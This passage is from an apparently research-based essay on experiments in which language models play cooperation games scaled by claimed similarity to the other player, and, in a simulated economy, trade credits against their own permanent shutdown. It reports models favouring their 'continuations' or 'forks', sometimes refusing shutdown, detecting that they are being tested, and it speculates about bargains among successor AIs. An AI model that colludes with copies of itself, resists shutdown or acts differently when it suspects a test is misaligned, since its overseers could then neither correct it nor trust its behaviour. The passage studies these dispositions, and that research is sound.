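| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reached 70% at 80% similarity, then fell back to 0% |
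| GPT-5.4 mini | Stayed at 0% |
| GPT-4o | Chose both moves at every level and cooperated slightly more as similarity rose |

The similarity at which a model should switch to cooperating depends on what "80% similar" means. Most models took it as the chance that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. Cooperating at similarity *b* is then worth 2*b* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better above 50%. A few responses assumed that the other player would otherwise do the opposite, which raises the threshold to 75%, as it was for the two programs. In one response at 80% similarity, Claude Haiku compared 1.6 for cooperating with 1.4 for defecting, which match this second reading.

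GPT-5.4 mini started from the same premise but reached the opposite conclusion. At 100% similarity, it reasoned as a follower of CDT would about a copy. It argued that defection is better whatever the other player does, that the other player would see this too, and that both would therefore defect.

Tests with different payoffs give some evidence that the other models were really calculating. When Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 or 10, and the payoff for defecting alone to 6 or 11, the threshold on the first reading fell to 20% or 10% respectively. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then began cooperating almost every time at somewhere between 10% and 30% similarity. Multiplying all the payoffs by three or ten leaves the threshold at 50%, and doing so barely changed the models' choices. Gemini also switched more sharply when it had more time to reason.

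Another model searched the players' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification and found that they nearly always appealed to their own payoff and rarely to the total for both. At high similarity, up to 96% of responses argued that similar players would reach the same decision. The models seem to have cooperated out of self-interest, as the theory of correlated cooperation predicts, but they had been instructed to be self-interested.

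The prompt's wording affected the models' choices more than it should have. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference rather than similarity, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference and Claude Haiku never cooperated. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

Kundu and colleagues also tried four other games, two of which resemble problems that possible successors might face. In a public goods game, three players each decide whether to give up one unit, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and shares equally among all three. A contributor gets half a unit back, plus another half for each other player who contributes, so contributing is the better choice when similarity is above 50%, the same threshold as in the prisoner's dilemma. But only Gemini contributed at high rates. DeepSeek and Gemma never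 contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether. A bargain among many possible AIs may therefore be harder to reach than one between two, even when the similarity threshold is the same.

The other game is chicken, in which two drivers who both go straight lose 10 each. Most models gave way about 90% of the time, and more often when told that the other driver was similar. But Gemma always went straight when told that the other driver was 0% similar. Its reasoning was that a completely different driver would not make the same choice, but two drivers who both reasoned this way would crash.

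### What models accept as evidence of similarity

So far the similarity scores had no basis. Kundu and colleagues next told five of the models that the scores came from tests, including hard academic questions, moral dilemmas, Newcomb-like problems and a survey of interests with questions such as how much one would like to drive a bus. The stated source of the score made almost no difference.

Two of the sources were controls. An outside process rolled dice or tossed coins and assigned a series of results to each player, so the score contained no information about either player. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated these scores as noise, and even then DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67% when the score was 100%. Gemini and Claude Haiku based their cooperation on the random scores.

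In a further test, Kundu and colleagues calculated real similarity scores and let the models play one another. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test, the models' answers agreed so rarely that they almost always defected, for an average payoff of 1.02. When each model instead judged its similarity to another by reading the other's answers and explanations, the average rose to 1.62, because the models judged themselves to be much more alike than their answers were.

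This is a problem for bargains between possible AIs that rely on correlated choices. No outsider could give an AI a score for its resemblance to an AI in another branch, so it would have to judge the resemblance itself, and these models judged it too generously. An AI that made the same mistake would give up resources for AIs that gave nothing in return. More capable AIs may well be more critical. The study mostly used cheaper models because of cost, and Kundu and colleagues expect that later models may question where a score comes from.

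### Copies, continuations and models with other goals

A possible successor might share an AI's goals or oppose them, so it also matters whether models treat other models differently depending on those models' goals. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tested this in a simulated economy. Each model earned credits by doing tasks and paid 10 credits a round for its upkeep. If its balance fell below zero, it would shut down permanently. It chose between packages that gave different amounts to itself and to another model, and the prompt described the other model in various ways.

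OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol valued another model's credits as highly as its own if the other was its "continuation", its "fork" or a model with similar goals, and less highly otherwise. It was usually willing to shut down if its continuation would gain 10,000 credits, but almost never if its fork would. The two descriptions differed only in that word, and in both, the other model had a copy of everything in Sol's context so far. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, behaved much like Sol.

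Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to almost every other model, valuing their credits equally with its own and choosing to shut down to keep another running. The main exception was a model that spent its spare credits on video games, which Fable was more willing to let shut down. Another model's goals therefore made some difference to both Sol and Fable, but Fable's main exception was a model that wasted its credits, not a rival with opposed aims.

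Perrault and Wilder also told the models that the test would run many times and that the measure of success was the average number of credits a model earned. Models that expect their copies to choose as they do can therefore earn more by helping one another. Fable began to favour its continuation and its fork over other models, but Sol and GLM became more selfish, even toward copies. Yet in the comparison that accompanied the Kimi experiment, Sol had named functional decision theory as the correct theory 100 times out of 100. A model's stated decision theory may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour, although Sol may have read the prompt as an instruction to collect credits for itself.

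Perrault and Wilder warn that current models' behaviour depends heavily on how a task is framed, and they expect later models to have more settled dispositions. The stakes were also imaginary, and the models sometimes detected this. GLM called the situation a test or simulation in 19% of the ordinary responses Perrault and Wilder checked.

In all these experiments, a model that cooperates might benefit another player whose choice is still open or whose welfare it seems to value. Willingness to cooperate with copies is not evidence that a model would punish people for having helped its rival, and Fable's generosity to strangers, if it lasted, would be slight evidence against such punishment.
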